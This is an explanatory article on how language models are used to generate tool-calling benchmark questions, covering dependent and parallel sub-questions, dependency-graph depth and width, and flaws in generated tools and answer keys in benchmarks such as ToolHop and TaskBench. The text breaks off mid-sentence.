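# Using Language Models to Write Test Questions for Tool Use: Dependent and Parallel Sub-Questions and the Validity of Their Answers

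## What a tool-use test question contains and how its sub-questions depend on each other

Large language models produce text, so they cannot check today's weather or book a meeting room on their own. They can do so through tool calling, also known as function calling, in which the model writes a structured request to run a named function, and a program runs the function and returns the result to the model. Researchers measure this skill with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that a model should be able to answer only by calling tools. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the shift from single calls, the focus of most earlier work, to tasks that take many calls, where a model must keep track of intermediate results and recover when a call fails.

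Test questions have grown longer, and language models now write many of them, often along with the tools and the answers. This makes large tests easier to produce, but it also makes it easier to miss a mistake in the answer key or a question that needs no tool.

### From tool description to final answer

Google's developer documentation *Function calling with the Gemini API* gives a small weather example. The developer writes a tool description containing the function's name (get_current_temperature), a sentence on what it does, and one required parameter, a location. The developer's program sends this description to the model with the user's question about the temperature in London. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of the function's name, the argument "London" and an identifier. The model cannot run functions, so the program runs the function and returns the result under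 the same identifier. The model then writes a final answer for the user. The description is the model's only information about the tool, so a vague description can cause a wrong call even when the function works correctly.

The cycle can repeat. A round is one pass through it, in which the model issues one or more calls and receives all their results. The trajectory is the full record of calls, results and the final answer. Xu and colleagues write it as τ = ((a₀, f₀), …, (a_T−1, f_T−1), Finish(y)), where each a is a call, each f is its result, and y is the final answer.

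### The parts of an item

An item is one test case. It has a question, a list of tools the model may use, and a reference answer for marking the model's answer. Many items also include reference calls, a sequence of tool calls that leads to the reference answer. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from IBM Research, includes all of this along with working Python code for every tool, so anyone can run the reference calls and check whether they produce the reference answer.

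If a question's tool list holds only the tools needed to answer it, the model never has to choose which ones to use. *ToolHop* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2025) contains 995 questions and 3,912 tools. Each question takes three to seven steps, and the steps total 3,912, so no question comes with a spare tool. Basu and colleagues add randomly chosen tools to their lists, so the same kind of question also tests whether the model can select the right tools.

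Some people still write test questions by hand. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, had annotators examine every call in their benchmark, WildToolBench, and they acknowledge that hand annotation limits how large the set can grow. It has 1,024 tasks in 256 dialogues. A generator, meaning a language model that writes questions, tools or answers, removes much of that labor and widens coverage. The questions in ToolHop span 47 subject areas, from films to family relationships, and come with 3,912 small programs, more than few teams would write by hand.

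Privacy is another reason. Logs of real requests are the best guide to what people want from tools, but they contain private information. Yu and colleagues put samples from real logs into the generator's prompt, and the generator wrote new scenarios of the same kind. This protects users as long as the generator does not copy details from the samples, which is one reason to keep human reviewers.

Ye and colleagues claim that most tool-use datasets become obsolete within one or two months because new models master them. They give no measurements to support that figure, and it may be too pessimistic, but a pipeline that can produce new, harder questions on demand is useful however quickly datasets become obsolete. New questions also cannot have appeared in the training data of existing models.

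### One question, worked through

One ToolHop question is on which day of the week the English inventor who developed the Richard Hornsby & Sons oil engine was born. It breaks into three sub-questions, each of which one tool call can settle:

1. Who developed the engine? Herbert Akroyd Stuart.
2. When was Herbert Akroyd Stuart born? On 28 January 1864.
3. Which day of the week was 28 January 1864? A Thursday.

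The item stores all three answers, and "Thursday" is the reference answer. The first tool, inventor_lookup, requires a company name and the name of an invention. Both are in the question, so the model can make that call at once. The second tool needs a person's name, which the model gets only from the first result, and the weekday tool needs a date, which it gets only from the second. These are dependent sub-questions, and a chain of them makes a multi-hop question, with one hop per step. A model that relies on the tools needs at least three rounds to answer this one.

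Now make the question longer. Was this inventor born on the same day of the week as the inventor of the engine that Maschinenfabrik Augsburg tested in 1897? The other man is Rudolf Diesel, born on 18 March 1858. That was also a Thursday, so the answer is yes. Diesel's half of the question needs the same kinds of calls and takes nothing from Akroyd Stuart's half. The two halves are parallel, and a model can work on both at once:

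| Round | Akroyd Stuart | Diesel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inventor of the Hornsby engine → Herbert Akroyd Stuart | Inventor of the Augsburg engine → Rudolf Diesel |
| 2 | Date of birth → 28 January 1864 | Date of birth → 18 March 1858 |
| 3 | Weekday → Thursday | Weekday → Thursday |

That makes six calls in three rounds. A model that makes one call at a time needs six rounds for the same work.

Small changes in wording alter this structure. If the question named Diesel directly, the model would not need the first lookup for him. That would leave five calls but still three rounds, because Akroyd Stuart's chain would be as long as before. A model can do the last step, seeing that both days are Thursdays, without a tool. If the item supplies a comparison tool and expects the model to use it, the original question needs a seventh call and a fourth round.

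### The dependency graph, its depth and its width

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, define the structure formally. They write a solution as a directed acyclic graph G = (C, E). C is the set of calls. E is the set of arrows between them, and the pair (cᵢ, cⱼ) belongs to E when call cⱼ depends on the result of call cᵢ. "Acyclic" means that the arrows never form a loop, since calls that wait for each other could never start. If a₁, a₂, a₃ are the Akroyd Stuart calls and d₁, d₂, d₃ the Diesel calls, then

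C = {a₁, a₂, a₃, d₁, d₂, d₃} and E = {(a₁, a₂), (a₂, a₃), (d₁, d₂), (d₂, d₃)}.

The depth of the graph is the number of calls on its longest chain, here three. If no call fails and a round can hold any number of calls, the depth is also the least number of rounds in which a model can finish. Each call in a chain needs the result of the one before it, so a chain of three calls takes at least three rounds. A model that sends every call as soon as its inputs arrive needs no more rounds than that. Some writers count the arrows along the chain instead of the calls, which gives a number smaller by one.

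The width is the size of the largest set of calls in which none depends on another, directly or through a chain. It is the most calls a model can usefully run at once, and here it is two. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) uses a related quantity called breadth, which is the number of calls divided by the depth. Its example question is whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. Answering it takes four calls, including one for the comparison, with a depth of three, so the breadth is 4/3 even though two calls can run together at the start. Because breadth is an average, it can be low even when one round is very wide. With a comparison call added, the Diesel question has seven calls, a depth of four and a breadth of 1.75, and its width is still two.

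E should contain only hard dependencies, where one tool requires a value or a state that another produces. *ParaAgent* (2026) distinguishes these from soft dependencies, where one tool tends to come before another but need not. Among some 50,000 tools, a panel of language models found 43,087 hard links and 104,416 soft ones. The exact counts deserve little weight because they are machine judgements, but they suggest that soft dependencies are more common. Drawing arrows for soft dependencies overstates the depth of a question and makes an efficient model look careless.

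The graph also depends on both the question and the available tools, and even when both are fixed, it describes only one of several solutions. For example, one NESTFUL item is to find the average of the multiples of 5 between 6 and 34. The reference solution adds 4 to 6, subtracts 4 from 34, adds the two results and divides by 2, which gives 20. The first two calls are parallel, and the depth is three. But the number 4 isn't in the question, and a solver who comes up with it has already noticed that the multiples run from 10 to 30, so they could skip the first two calls.

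### Four shapes of question

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*, sort questions into four shapes. The running example can take all of them:

| Shape | Example | Calls | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | Which weekday was 28 January 1864? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parallel single-hop | Which weekdays were 28 January 1864 and 18 March 1858? | 2 | 1 | 2 |
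| Multi-hop | On which weekday was the inventor of the Hornsby engine born? | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Parallel multi-hop | Was he born on the same weekday as the inventor of the Augsburg engine? | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Existing benchmarks cover these shapes unevenly and under names of their own. The most widely used is the one that Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe. Its single-turn part has four categories:

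- Simple: one tool on offer, one call to make.
- Multiple: two to four tools on offer, still one call. The name refers to the tools, and it misleads many readers.
- Parallel: several calls to the same tool. In one item the user wants songs by Taylor Swift for 20 minutes and by Maroon 5 for 15, which takes two calls to a Spotify tool.
- Parallel-Multiple: several calls spread over different tools, such as the weather in Ottawa and the probability of five wins in ten attempts.

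In all four categories, E is empty. Simple and Multiple items are single-hop and the other two categories are parallel single-hop, so a model can get full marks without passing a result from one call to the next. BFCL also has a multi-turn part, in which calls act on a shared, changing state. Researchers disagree about what that part contains. According to the ToolHop paper, it has meaningful interdependencies between tools, but Yu and colleagues' comparison table lists the same version of BFCL as having no sequential tool use.

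NESTFUL, by contrast, focuses on dependent calls. Of its 1,861 items, 1,415 come from a set of mathematical word problems and need 5.1 calls on average. The other 446 come from general programming functions and need 2.1 calls on average. Some items are simple chains. For example, to find the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet on a side, the reference calls compute the poster's area, halve it, divide by π and take the square root. Others, like the item about the multiples of 5, are parallel multi-hop because they have branches that meet.

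### Why the two relations test different abilities

A model that misjudges a dependency can err in two directions, and the costs are very different.

If a model sends a dependent call too early, it has to make up an argument that it does not have yet. Ye and colleagues give an example from ToolHop. The question is what remains after subtracting 3 from the reversed birth year of the man who ran an experiment called Operation Lighthouse with Wernher von Braun. The model Qwen2.5-32B sent five calls at once. Two were lookups, and in the other three it had already filled in 1912, 2191 and 2188 without waiting for the lookup results. The year 1912 is von Braun's birth year, not the other man's. Both lookups then returned nothing. The arithmetic tools work on any number they receive, so they returned 2191 and 2188, and the model gave 2188 as its answer.

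Premature calls were common in that family of models. The versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters made parallel calls in 70.1% and 75.08% of ToolHop's questions, although those questions are chains, and answered 26.38% and 25.03% correctly. The 72-billion version made parallel calls in 3.82% of the questions and answered 45.43% correctly. Larger models tend to do better, so premature calls cannot explain the whole gap, but accuracy did not improve between 14 and 32 billion parameters.

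Some premature calls return an error, which is much better than returning a plausible but wrong result. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, describes a model that tries to update a file in the same batch as the call that creates it. The update depends on a state, the file's existence, and the tool returns an error because the file doesn't exist yet. The model can read the error and repeat the call. A weekday tool that receives an invented date returns a valid weekday and no error.

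Models make up values partly because of the interface. NESTFUL gives every call a label, and a later call can cite an earlier output by that label, so a model can write the whole chain in advance without making up any values. Otani and colleagues used a similar notation on 3,044 questions to compare planning every call before the first one runs with deciding on each call after seeing the last result. They found no evidence that going step by step was more accurate, and it used two to three times as many tokens (the word pieces that models read and write, and by which providers charge). When planning in advance, the model could still replan if a call failed. The result supports the view that planning a dependent call early is harmless, as long as the model doesn't have to fill in a value before it exists.

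The opposite mistake is to send parallel calls one after another. This doesn't make the answer worse, but each delayed call adds a round trip, as Anthropic's *Encouraging parallel tool calls with a batch tool* (2025) points out. It also uses more tokens, because the model rereads the whole conversation in each round. If the question and tool descriptions take p tokens and each result takes r, then, ignoring the short text of the calls, a model that handles the Diesel question one call at a time reads 7p + 21r tokens to reach its answer. A model that makes the same calls in three rounds reads 4p + 12r, which is four sevenths as much for any p and r. *E-Bench* (2026) shows the same tendency in realistic product tasks, where models that issue more calls per turn usually use fewer tokens per task.

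Making calls later than necessary can lower accuracy only when the number of rounds is capped. *W&D* (2026) reports that on research tasks, making more calls per step raises accuracy when few steps are allowed but may bring no benefit when many are. If a benchmark stopped every model after five rounds, a sequential model would fail the Diesel question even if it understood the problem well.

Test scores support the idea that making parallel calls and making dependent calls are separate abilities. Popescu and colleagues tested small models on both BFCL and NESTFUL. Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% on BFCL's Parallel category, and its calls led to the right answer on 34.5% of NESTFUL items. Ouro, a fine-tuned 2.6-billion-parameter model, scored lower on Parallel (83.0%) but higher on NESTFUL (37.1%). This change in ranking is better evidence than the drop in scores between benchmarks, which is hard to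 interpret because the benchmarks also differ in other ways, including sequence length and label notation.

In WildToolBench, Claude-4-Sonnet, a 2025 model, solved 54.78% of the parallel tasks, 31.25% of the sequential ones and 25.00% of those that mix the two. The sequential figure is uncertain because it seems to come from only sixteen tasks, since every sequential score in the results is a multiple of 6.25 points. The gap between parallel and mixed tasks is based on more tasks and appears for every model in the main results. Mixed tasks need some care in marking, because calls from independent chains may come in any order. The Diesel question has twenty valid orders even for a model that makes one call at a time.

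### Which hops can be checked by calculation

Some hops behind the reference answer are much easier to confirm than others. Finding the weekday takes only arithmetic. 1 January 1900 was a Monday, and 28 January 1864 was 13,122 days earlier, or 1,874 weeks and four days, so it was a Thursday. Diesel was born another 2,142 days earlier, exactly 306 weeks, so the two men were born on the same weekday. A program can check every such item with very little computation.

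A checker needs a source, such as a biography or a patent record, to confirm that Akroyd Stuart developed the Hornsby engine and that he was born on 28 January 1864, because neither fact can be calculated. The same goes for Diesel's name and date. Running the benchmark's own tool is no substitute. In the code that Ye and colleagues print for inventor_lookup, the name Herbert Akroyd Stuart appears as fixed text, so the call can only return what the generator wrote. NESTFUL's word problems are easier to check because every hop is a computation. Basu and colleagues could run the reference calls and drop each problem where the result differed from the answer in the original dataset.

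In the Akroyd Stuart question, the hops that need a source come first, so any error in them carries into the calculation. If either birth date is off by one day, the weekdays no longer match and the answer to the Diesel question changes from yes to no. An error of exactly a week would go unnoticed because the weekday stays the same. The yes-or-no format hides other errors too, since two wrong dates will fall on the same weekday about one time in seven, and a model that guesses will often be right. Asking for both dates along with the yes or no would expose most of these errors.

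## Writing the question first and building tools to fit it

A team that wants dependent sub-questions can collect tools and then write questions that use them, or it can take a multi-hop question and build one tool for each step. Ye and colleagues built ToolHop the second way. They argue that tools from unrelated sources often can't use one another's outputs, so a question written around them may not have steps that depend on one another. A multi-hop question already has dependent steps, regardless of who writes the tools.

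The drawback is that each tool is built for one question. It is a small program that a generator wrote to return one known answer, and what the test measures depends a good deal on how that program handles any input other than the expected one.

### Where the questions come from

The questions came from *MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which extends questions from three older datasets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. In those datasets, the answer appears in a passage supplied with the question, so a model can often pick out a likely name without following the steps. *MoreHopQA* adds a layer to each question that requires common sense, arithmetic or symbolic work, such as rearranging digits, so that the model has to produce the answer instead of copying it. Its dataset card describes the process as semi-automated.

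Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues had already built such chains in *MuSiQue*, composing multi-hop questions from pairs of single-hop questions in which one step relies on information from the other.

ToolHop's questions show this layering. The Akroyd Stuart question requires finding two facts and then working out a weekday. Another requires finding the director of the film *Little Joe* and the first name of the director's father, then giving that name's first letter in lowercase. In both, the calculation comes last because it is the part that MoreHopQA added.

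Each MoreHopQA question splits into at least three sub-questions with their own answers, so Ye and colleagues had a full answer key, including intermediate answers, before they built any tools. The intermediate answers matter because a correct final answer is weak evidence that the steps were correct. Schnitzler and colleagues found that GPT-4 got every sub-question right only 38.7% of the time, and Llama3-70B 33.4%.

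### ToolHop's three stages

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, helped to turn each sub-question into a working tool in three stages.

The first is tool creation. Ye and colleagues give GPT-4o one sub-question and a worked example, and instruct it to "Design a tool that can solve the problem". GPT-4o replies with a name, a description and a list of parameters. For the sub-question about the Hornsby engine, it wrote inventor_lookup, with two required parameters and two optional ones. The tool is supposed to be general, so that its name and description don't give the answer away. According to one note in the prompt, the tool should be "versatile enough to handle similar queries for different sports figures". This note suits few of ToolHop's 47 subject areas and looks like a leftover from an early example, but it probably did no harm.

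Ye and colleagues write that the tool descriptions preserve the dependencies between steps, but their printed prompt has a slot for only one sub-question. As far as the prompt shows, GPT-4o designs each tool without information about the others, and the link between them comes entirely from the question. If one tool returns a date in words and the next expects digits, the model being tested has to convert it.

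In the second stage, document refinement, GPT-4o rewrites each tool description. It is told to add parameters and make their types more complex "while maintaining compatibility with the original functionality". The average number of parameters per tool rose from 3.49 to 5.91. For example, inventor_lookup gained a patent number, a date range and an output format. Some simple types also became structured ones, so the tool that reverses a number takes a list even when there is only one number to reverse.

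Nearly all of the growth is in optional parameters. Ye and colleagues' counts give an average of about 1.4 required parameters per tool both before and after refinement. A model can omit the other four or five and still make a valid call, so refinement lengthens the descriptions much more than it makes the calls harder to write.

The third stage is code generation. GPT-4o is given the refined description, the sub-question and its known answer, and writes a Python function. The main instruction is to "Implement the function logic to produce the correct answer for the given question". The function must also return useful error messages for bad input and "Simulate additional return values" where the description specifies them. Ye and colleagues say they verified the generated code but do not explain how.

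Of the 995 finished questions, 428 have three tools and 353 have four, together 78% of the set. Another 136 have five tools, 10 have six and 68 have seven. All the tools run on the tester's own machine, so they cost nothing to call and don't change or go offline as web services do.

### From chains to all four shapes

ToolHop contains only chains. In August 2025, Ye and colleagues published a longer pipeline that covers all four shapes of question. It is part of a training framework called FTRL. People wrote the questions this time, and GPT-4o again helped build the tools. The pipeline has five stages.

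**Scenario decomposition.** The team writes questions in each shape, from single-hop to parallel multi-hop, and splits them into sub-questions.

In the document generation step, GPT-4o writes one tool description per sub-question. The prompt is close to ToolHop's, but it replaces the mention of sports figures with "different but similar queries" and adds two worked examples. One example is a distance calculator with eight parameters for finding the walking distance from a street address to a school. This example is fairly cluttered, with two separate ways to avoid toll roads.

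In the function integration step, GPT-4o reads all the tool descriptions for a question and has to "identify any tools with the same functionality and merge them if needed". The question about Akroyd Stuart and Diesel would start with six descriptions and end with three: an inventor lookup, a birth-date lookup and a weekday tool, each of which the tested model must call twice. Merging removes a hint, because a list with exactly one tool per sub-question, like ToolHop's, is close to a plan of the solution.

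**Complexity scaling.** GPT-4o adds parameters and broadens each tool, much as in ToolHop's second stage. One new instruction is that "each parameter value is an objective entity", presumably because a program can't easily match free text. The toolset also gains tools that the question doesn't need. None of the five prompts that Ye and colleagues print produces these spare tools, so it is unclear how closely the spare tools resemble the useful ones. If they are obviously irrelevant, they lengthen the toolset without making the question much harder.

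**Localized deployment.** GPT-4o writes a Python function from each description and the question-answer pairs that the tool must serve. The code must rely "only on Python3's built-in libraries". When optional parameters keep their default values, the stored answer must be "a substring of the return value", so the function can return other text around it.

A final verification prompt gives GPT-4o the finished code and a question and asks for the call that solves it, "ensuring that all parameter values are derived from the problem". If the function can't solve the problem, GPT-4o returns null. This is a sensible check that a solution exists. But GPT-4o can read the code when it writes the call, while a model taking the test sees only the description. A tool can therefore pass the check even if it accepts only one spelling of a name and the description doesn't mention that spelling.

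The pipeline produced 2,215 training questions and 200 test questions, with no overlap between the two:

| Shape | Training questions | Average sub-questions | Test questions | Average sub-questions | Average tools offered in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 500 | 1.00 | 50 | 1.00 | 7.96 |
| Parallel single-hop | 500 | 2.10 | 50 | 2.02 | 7.48 |
| Multi-hop | 500 | 4.71 | 50 | 5.72 | 10.34 |
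| Parallel multi-hop | 715 | 6.97 | 50 | 7.66 | 11.26 |

The spare tools matter most in the single-hop items, where the model must pick one tool out of about eight. The multi-hop test items have about one more sub-question than the training ones.

The parallel single-hop row tests only small numbers of parallel calls. Its 50 questions average 2.02 sub-questions, or 101 in total. Since a parallel question needs at least two, 49 of them have exactly two and one has three. These questions would not distinguish a model that loses track at five parallel calls from one that can handle twenty.

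### What happens when an argument is wrong

A lookup tool that can't reach the internet or a database has to store its facts in its own code. This is the weak point of building tools to fit the question, because the generator already has the answer the function must return, and the easiest function to write is one that returns that answer for any input. The stored answer can also be false, even when the tool returns it as intended.

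The inventor_lookup function comes close to that easiest case. Ye and colleagues print only the first part of its code, which pairs whatever company and invention the model supplied with the fixed name Akroyd Stuart. Unless a later line checks those values, a call with Maschinenfabrik Augsburg and the diesel engine would return Akroyd Stuart as the inventor. A model that misread the question and sent the wrong company would still get the right name back and reach a correct final answer.

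They print a second function, album_release_date_finder, in full. Its description promises a "comprehensive database", and the code holds one album, U2's *Boy*, with 20 October 1980 as the main release date. Following the code line by line gives these results:

| Arguments | Result |
|---|---|
| album "Boy" | 1980-10-20 |
| album "boy" | error, album not found |
| album "Boy", artist "u2" | error, artist does not match |
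| album "Boy", version "remastered" | 1980-10-20 |
| album "Boy", region "Japan" | 1980-10-20 |
| album "Boy", version "deluxe" | 2008-07-21 |
| album "Boy", version "deluxe", region "US" | 1980-10-20 |

This function is better than the fragment of inventor_lookup because it rejects a wrong title or artist. The extra parameters from the refinement stage add little, though, because the code returns the main date without a warning when it doesn't recognise the version, region or language. The last row shows a bug. The code looks up the version first and then overwrites the result with the region's date, so a model that wrongly asks for the deluxe edition still gets the original date if it also names the United States. Yet a harmless difference in capitalisation makes the call fail.

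Another example comes from the *Little Joe* question. GPT-4o, this time as the model under test, called a tool to find the father of the director, Jessica Hausner, and got an error because it had left out the required argument data_source. It tried again with the placeholder value "default" and received the right name, Rudolf Hausner.

So a tool can return the right answer even when its argument is wrong or empty. This problem is limited to lookup tools, which make up most of the early hops in ToolHop's chains. Calculation tools seem to use their arguments, as in the Operation Lighthouse item, where they correctly processed the wrong man's birth year. Where a lookup ignores its arguments, the item still tests whether the model picks the right tools in a workable order, but not whether it passes the right values between them, which is most of what makes a multi-hop question hard.

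The opposite fault, a tool that returns no data for a reasonable call, is also common enough to appear in the published examples. In the Operation Lighthouse item, the biography tool had no data on Wernher von Braun, a famous engineer, because the stored answer concerned somebody else. A real biography service would have returned his birth year, and the model could have gone on to a plausible wrong answer. In ToolHop, looking up the wrong person tends to return an error at once, which hints that an earlier step was wrong. The missing data also prevents a careful model from using the tools to double-check a fact.

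Ye and colleagues print two cases from the August test set that they attribute to model mistakes, but the tool was partly at fault in both. One question is who succeeded Emir Nawaf of Kuwait after his death in December 2023. The failing call gave the emir's name without his title, put "Emir" in a separate role field, and specified the national level of government. The tool found no successor. The successful call put "Emir" in the name field and left out the level of government. Either difference could have caused the failure, and neither makes the first call a worse request for information.

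The other question is where Palestinians and Israeli police clashed on 5 April 2023. A call with the event type "clash" and the right date found nothing, while a call with a string of keywords and a date range returned the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Here too, it is hard to see how the model could have known from the description which call to make.

This matters more when the same pipeline produces both the training and the test questions. A model that trains on these tools may pick up patterns in GPT-4o's code, such as keeping titles inside names, and score better on the matching test set for that reason alone. This can't fully explain the gains of the models that Ye and colleagues trained, since those models also improved on most of the outside benchmarks tested.

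Ye and colleagues don't report, for either set, how many tools accept a wrong argument or how many reject a correct one. The first number would be easy to get by calling each lookup tool with a name from another item and checking whether it returns the stored answer. This would be worth doing because the ToolHop project page now lists 35 models, up from 14 in the paper, and a fault in the tools affects every comparison among them.

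### Invented tools without stored answers

Two later projects also invent their tools but keep the answers out of the code. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolForge*, set out to make training data. Like MoreHopQA, ToolForge starts from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and takes from them a question, its answer and the passages that support it. The team designed 19 search tools by hand, for fields such as economics, politics and science, and gave each one 20 variants. A variant T joins the set S of accepted tools only if

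mean cosine similarity(T, S) > θ_c and mean BM25 similarity(T, S) < θ_b.

The first score compares meanings, and the second uses BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, to compare wording. The thresholds θ_c and θ_b select tools that do similar jobs but are worded differently, so a model in training can't rely on a familiar name. The rule skips the first condition while S has fewer than two members.

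These tools have a name, a description and parameters, but no code behind them. To write a training conversation, a language model plans the calls that lead to the known answer, and the pipeline fills in each result with passages. The result of a good call includes the supporting passage from the original dataset, while the result of a deliberately bad call contains only passages found by keyword search. The model in training has to read the passages and decide whether they answer the sub-question. Chen and colleagues made 4,250 such conversations, 89.4% of which contain only one tool call.

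They also made four small test sets from the same kinds of question, sorted by whether the solution takes one round or several and one tool or several. During testing, each call searches Wikipedia and returns the ten best passages. A wrong query then returns the wrong passages, as it would in real use, which removes the problem with inventor_lookup. But a good query can also miss the right passage. When Chen and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a small collection guaranteed to contain the evidence, their own model's average accuracy on the four sets rose from 54.1% to 85.3%. On questions that need only one call, it rose from 20.0% to 78.3%, so many of the apparent errors in tool use came from the search.

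*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaces tool code entirely with a language model that acts as the tool. It is offered for both training and evaluation, but its proportions favour training, with about 5,900 tools and only a few dozen tasks that use them. The tools are generated in four levels, from field to sub-domain to task to tool. In the published example, these are financial trading, options trading strategies, calculating implied volatility, and a Black–Scholes calculator. A task therefore still precedes the tool, but the finished test question is written afterwards.

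The example also shows that the levels can fit together loosely. Implied volatility is the volatility at which the Black–Scholes formula reproduces an option's market price. The generated calculator takes volatility as an input and returns the price. Unless another tool in the set computes implied volatility directly, a model could find it only by trying values until the price matched. ToolHop's method has faults, but it guarantees that a tool exists for each step.

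For test tasks, a generator writes the question together with a record of the situation, which Castellani and colleagues call metadata. In one task, the model being tested must process a customer's return of running shoes. The record lists the customers, orders, return policies and warehouses, and its price of $119.99 and tax of $9.60 match those in the question. When the model being tested makes a call, the simulating model first checks the arguments against the tool's description, then writes a reply consistent with the record. If a valid call concerns something that isn't in the record, the simulating model invents a realistic reply. A wrong lookup can therefore return a plausible wrong result, which is closer to real life than ToolHop's immediate error, but nobody has written down in advance what that result should be.

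The simulator also makes mistakes. Castellani and colleagues checked 698 replies. When the record determined the right reply, 98% were correct, and on the other calls, including many malformed ones, 94% were. They then ran the simulator on 20 tools from another benchmark that have real code, and 151 of 161 replies matched the code's. These rates are good for a single call, but people worked out that the shoe return takes at least 19. If each reply had an independent 98% chance of being right, all 19 would be right only about 68% of the time. A second language model, which audits the replies and can trigger a retry, should improve on that. Tools that run stored code may also have errors, but those errors are the same for every model tested.

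## Starting from existing tools and sampling chains of calls

Other teams work in the opposite order from Ye and colleagues. They collect existing tools, choose a few that could work together, and ask a generator to write a question that needs them. No tool then has to contain the answer to one particular question, and the team can fix the number and order of calls in advance. The hard part, as Ye and colleagues pointed out, is finding tools that can use one another's outputs.

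### Tools picked together without a link

In *ToolLLM*, an early large-scale example of starting from existing tools, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected web services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and removed the unreliable ones. That left 16,464 callable functions in 3,451 services, covering 49 categories such as weather and sports. They used the resulting dataset, ToolBench, mainly for training, but they also tested models on questions from the same pipeline.

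For each batch of questions, Qin and colleagues sampled several functions and gave ChatGPT their documentation along with three examples written by people. ChatGPT wrote questions and listed the functions each one would need. A filter dropped any question whose list named a function outside the sample, which left 197,479 questions. ChatGPT looked for solutions only after writing the questions, so there was no guarantee that every question had one. It searched by calling the real services and backtracking from dead ends. This produced 126,486 pairs of question and solution, a loss of about a third of the questions.

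Qin and colleagues saw that links between RapidAPI services are sparse and that a random handful rarely suits a single natural question, so they drew two to five services from the same category or collection, with at most three functions from each. Tools chosen this way are related but not necessarily dependent. For example, a weather forecast service and an air quality service both take the name of a city, and neither needs the other's result, so a question that uses both has two calls and a depth of one. *VAKRA*, an IBM benchmark paper (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), lists ToolLLM's test as having neither nested calls nor multi-hop questions.

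*Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem. In a pilot, a model explored nearly 1,000 real tools at random but could never use one call's result in the next. Almost every question from the pilot was a single lookup.

### The graph method

The usual remedy is to work out which tools can feed one another before choosing any. The method has six steps:

1. List the tools with their inputs and outputs.
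2. Draw an arrow from one tool to another wherever an output of the first can serve as an input of the second.
3. Sample a connected piece of this graph with the size and shape you want.
4. Choose starting values for the inputs that no earlier call supplies, and point every other input at an earlier result.
5. Have a generator write a question that gives the starting values and holds back everything the calls are meant to find.
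6. Run the calls and store the last result as the reference answer.

Pipelines differ in the order of the last three steps, and some skip the last one. The tool graph holds every link that could be useful, so it differs from the dependency graph of a single question, which uses only a small part of those links.

Here are four tools that could produce the question about Herbert Akroyd Stuart's birthday:

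| Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| inventor_lookup | company name, invention | person's name |
| birth_date | person's name | date |
| weekday | date | name of a weekday |
| translate | text | text |

If the program that draws the arrows distinguishes only text from dates, it draws eight of the twelve possible arrows. One runs from weekday to birth_date, because the names of weekdays and people are both text. A generator given this pair has to write something like "When was Thursday born?" If the program also distinguishes people from weekdays, four arrows remain. Two make up the Akroyd Stuart chain, and the other two lead into translate, which accepts any text.

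Unsound arrows spoil a larger share of chains as the chains get longer. The eight arrows allow ten chains of three different tools, and although half of the arrows are sound, only two of the chains are. One is the Akroyd Stuart chain, and the other starts from a date of birth and ends by translating the weekday.

### Who writes the plan

In *TaskBench*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) used the graph method to generate 17,331 items with GPT-4 from three tool graphs. In the graphs for AI models from the Hugging Face platform and for multimedia tools, an arrow means that the type of an output (image, text, audio) matches the type of an input. In the third graph, which covers everyday services such as shopping and web search, an arrow means only that one call may come after another. This graph has 40 tools and 1,560 arrows (40 × 39), so every tool has an arrow to every other. Sampling from it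 is therefore the same as picking tools at random and putting them in some order.

From each graph they sampled single tools, chains and branching pieces in the ratio 3:7:8. GPT-4 wrote a user request from the sampled piece, a step they call back-instruct, and then filled in the arguments and wrote the final plan. To see whether the arrows helped, three experts rated sampled items from one to five:

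| What GPT-4 received | Naturalness | Complexity | Fit between request and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled tools and their arrows | 3.89 | 4.01 | 3.66 |
| Sampled tools only | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.62 |
| All tools, with a free choice | 2.18 | 2.01 | 3.64 |

Sampling made the requests more complex and more natural, and the arrows helped further. Some of that gain comes from the scoring, though, because the raters' definition of naturalness includes how typical the dependencies between tools are. The requests fit their plans about equally well in all three cases.

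TaskBench's tools are only descriptions, and GPT-4 made up file names such as "example.png", so nobody can run its plans to see whether they work. To fix both problems, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *m&m's* with 33 working tools: 13 machine-learning models, 11 image-processing functions and 9 public web services. They linked tools by type, sampled a sequence of up to three, and took a real starting input from an existing dataset. In one example, the user has a photo of a garment, an image classifier identifies it as a kimono, and a Wikipedia search explains what a kimono is.

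GPT-4 wrote the user's request, but a program wrote the plan. The program copied the tool names from the sampled sequence, put the real input into the first call, and made each later argument a pointer to an earlier output, so GPT-4 could not invent a tool or omit a link between calls. The exception was tools that generate text or images, where GPT-4 rewrote the prompt to suit the request, for example from "a shark" to an image of a shark for a children's book cover.

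Three annotators then judged whether each plan fully solved its request. All three said yes for only 1,565 of 4,427 pairs, or 35%. Unanimity is a strict standard, but the figure shows that a correctly copied plan can still fail to answer the request GPT-4 wrote for it. Ma and colleagues then removed some items that used the most common tools, which left 882 items for testing.

### Finding links that hold

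Matching types by hand is manageable for 33 tools. For larger collections, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniToolBench*, ask a language model about every ordered pair of tools. They don't use its yes or no directly. They read the scores ℓ_yes and ℓ_no that the model gives to the two words and turn them into a probability:

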